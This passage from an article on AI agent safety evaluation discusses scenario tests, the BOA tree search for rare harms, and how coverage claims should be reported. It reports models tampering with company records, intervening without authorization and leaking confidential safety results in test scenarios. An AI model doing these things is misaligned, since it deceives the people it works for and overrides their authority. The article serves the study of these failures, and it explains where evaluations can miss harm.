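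Sample size is only part of the reason. In a scenario about a founder hiding a payment from investors, DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none, a gap too large to be due to chance. But Lynch and colleagues had developed the scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and different models might have tampered with records in another version. The models' ranking also changed between scenarios. Grok 4.3 tampered with records in 19 of 20 runs but intervened without authorization in only 3 of 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, one of the lowest rates.

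A third scenario shows how much one revision can change the results. Opus 4.5 never leaked confidential safety results in the final 20 runs, but it had done so more often in earlier versions of the scenario, where a human character played a more active part. Lynch and colleagues say the next step is a fixed set of shared scenarios that favors no developer.

### Rare outcomes at one setting

Even with a well-chosen scenario, ordinary runs may miss unlikely harm. If one run in a thousand is harmful, it takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one. BOA, the search by Lin and colleagues, instead explores what the agent could do at a single setting.

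BOA builds a tree of possible continuations, a few tokens at a time. It starts by trying many different openings, then goes deeper into branches that a judge rates as likely to become unsafe. When a branch contains a tool call, the simulated environment carries it out and the search continues from the result. BOA drops branches whose probability falls too far below that of a typical run of the same length. The safety score is then

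probability of the safe runs kept / probability of all the runs kept.

BOA calculates its score over only the runs it keeps. Suppose those runs have a total probability of 32%, of which 30 points are safe and 2 are unsafe. The score is 30/32, or 0.94. The runs BOA left out have a total probability of 68%, so the unsafe rate over all runs could be anywhere from 2% to 70%. A report should therefore give the total probability explored along with the score. For their experiments, Lin and colleagues also describe the score as the fraction of explored runs judged safe, which is a different quantity unless the runs are weighted by probability.

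The BOA evaluation covered four open models and 72 prompts, with up to ten minutes of computing per prompt. For most of the models, BOA's search generated about as many tokens as 10 to 20 ordinary runs. The evaluation compared BOA only with the model's single most likely run, but a comparison with 10 to 20 ordinary runs would be fairer.

BOA needs control over how the model picks tokens, which outside testers of commercial models often lack. Its results also depend on the judge being correct and on the same tool call always giving the same result. It can't reduce the number of settings to check in a boundary search, and its main use there would be as a second check on a few settings just inside the safe region, where rare harm matters most.

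### What a coverage statement should report

A reader can judge a coverage claim only with these details:

- which of the four meanings of coverage the figure uses
- the exact agent, including the model version, harness, tools, memory and sampling settings
- every parameter with its range, and what stayed fixed
- how the tester chose the settings, and which models they used to tune the scenario
- the number of runs, how many started fresh, and how many were harmful
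- the tolerance, and the judge's two error rates with the size of the human-labeled sample
- for a fitted map, the kernel, how the tester set its length scales, and the width of the intervals
- predicted and observed harm on random settings kept out of the search
- the largest unsafe region that the tests could easily have missed

For the purchasing agent, an honest statement might read: "We drew 300 orders at random from last year's records and ran each once with a fresh copy of the current agent. Lawyers checked every run and found no breaches. With 95% confidence, the agent breaks the law on fewer than 1% of such orders. If one kind of order always leads to a breach and makes up 0.5% of the total, there was a 22% chance that our sample would include none of that kind. We did not test targets beyond those in last year's records."
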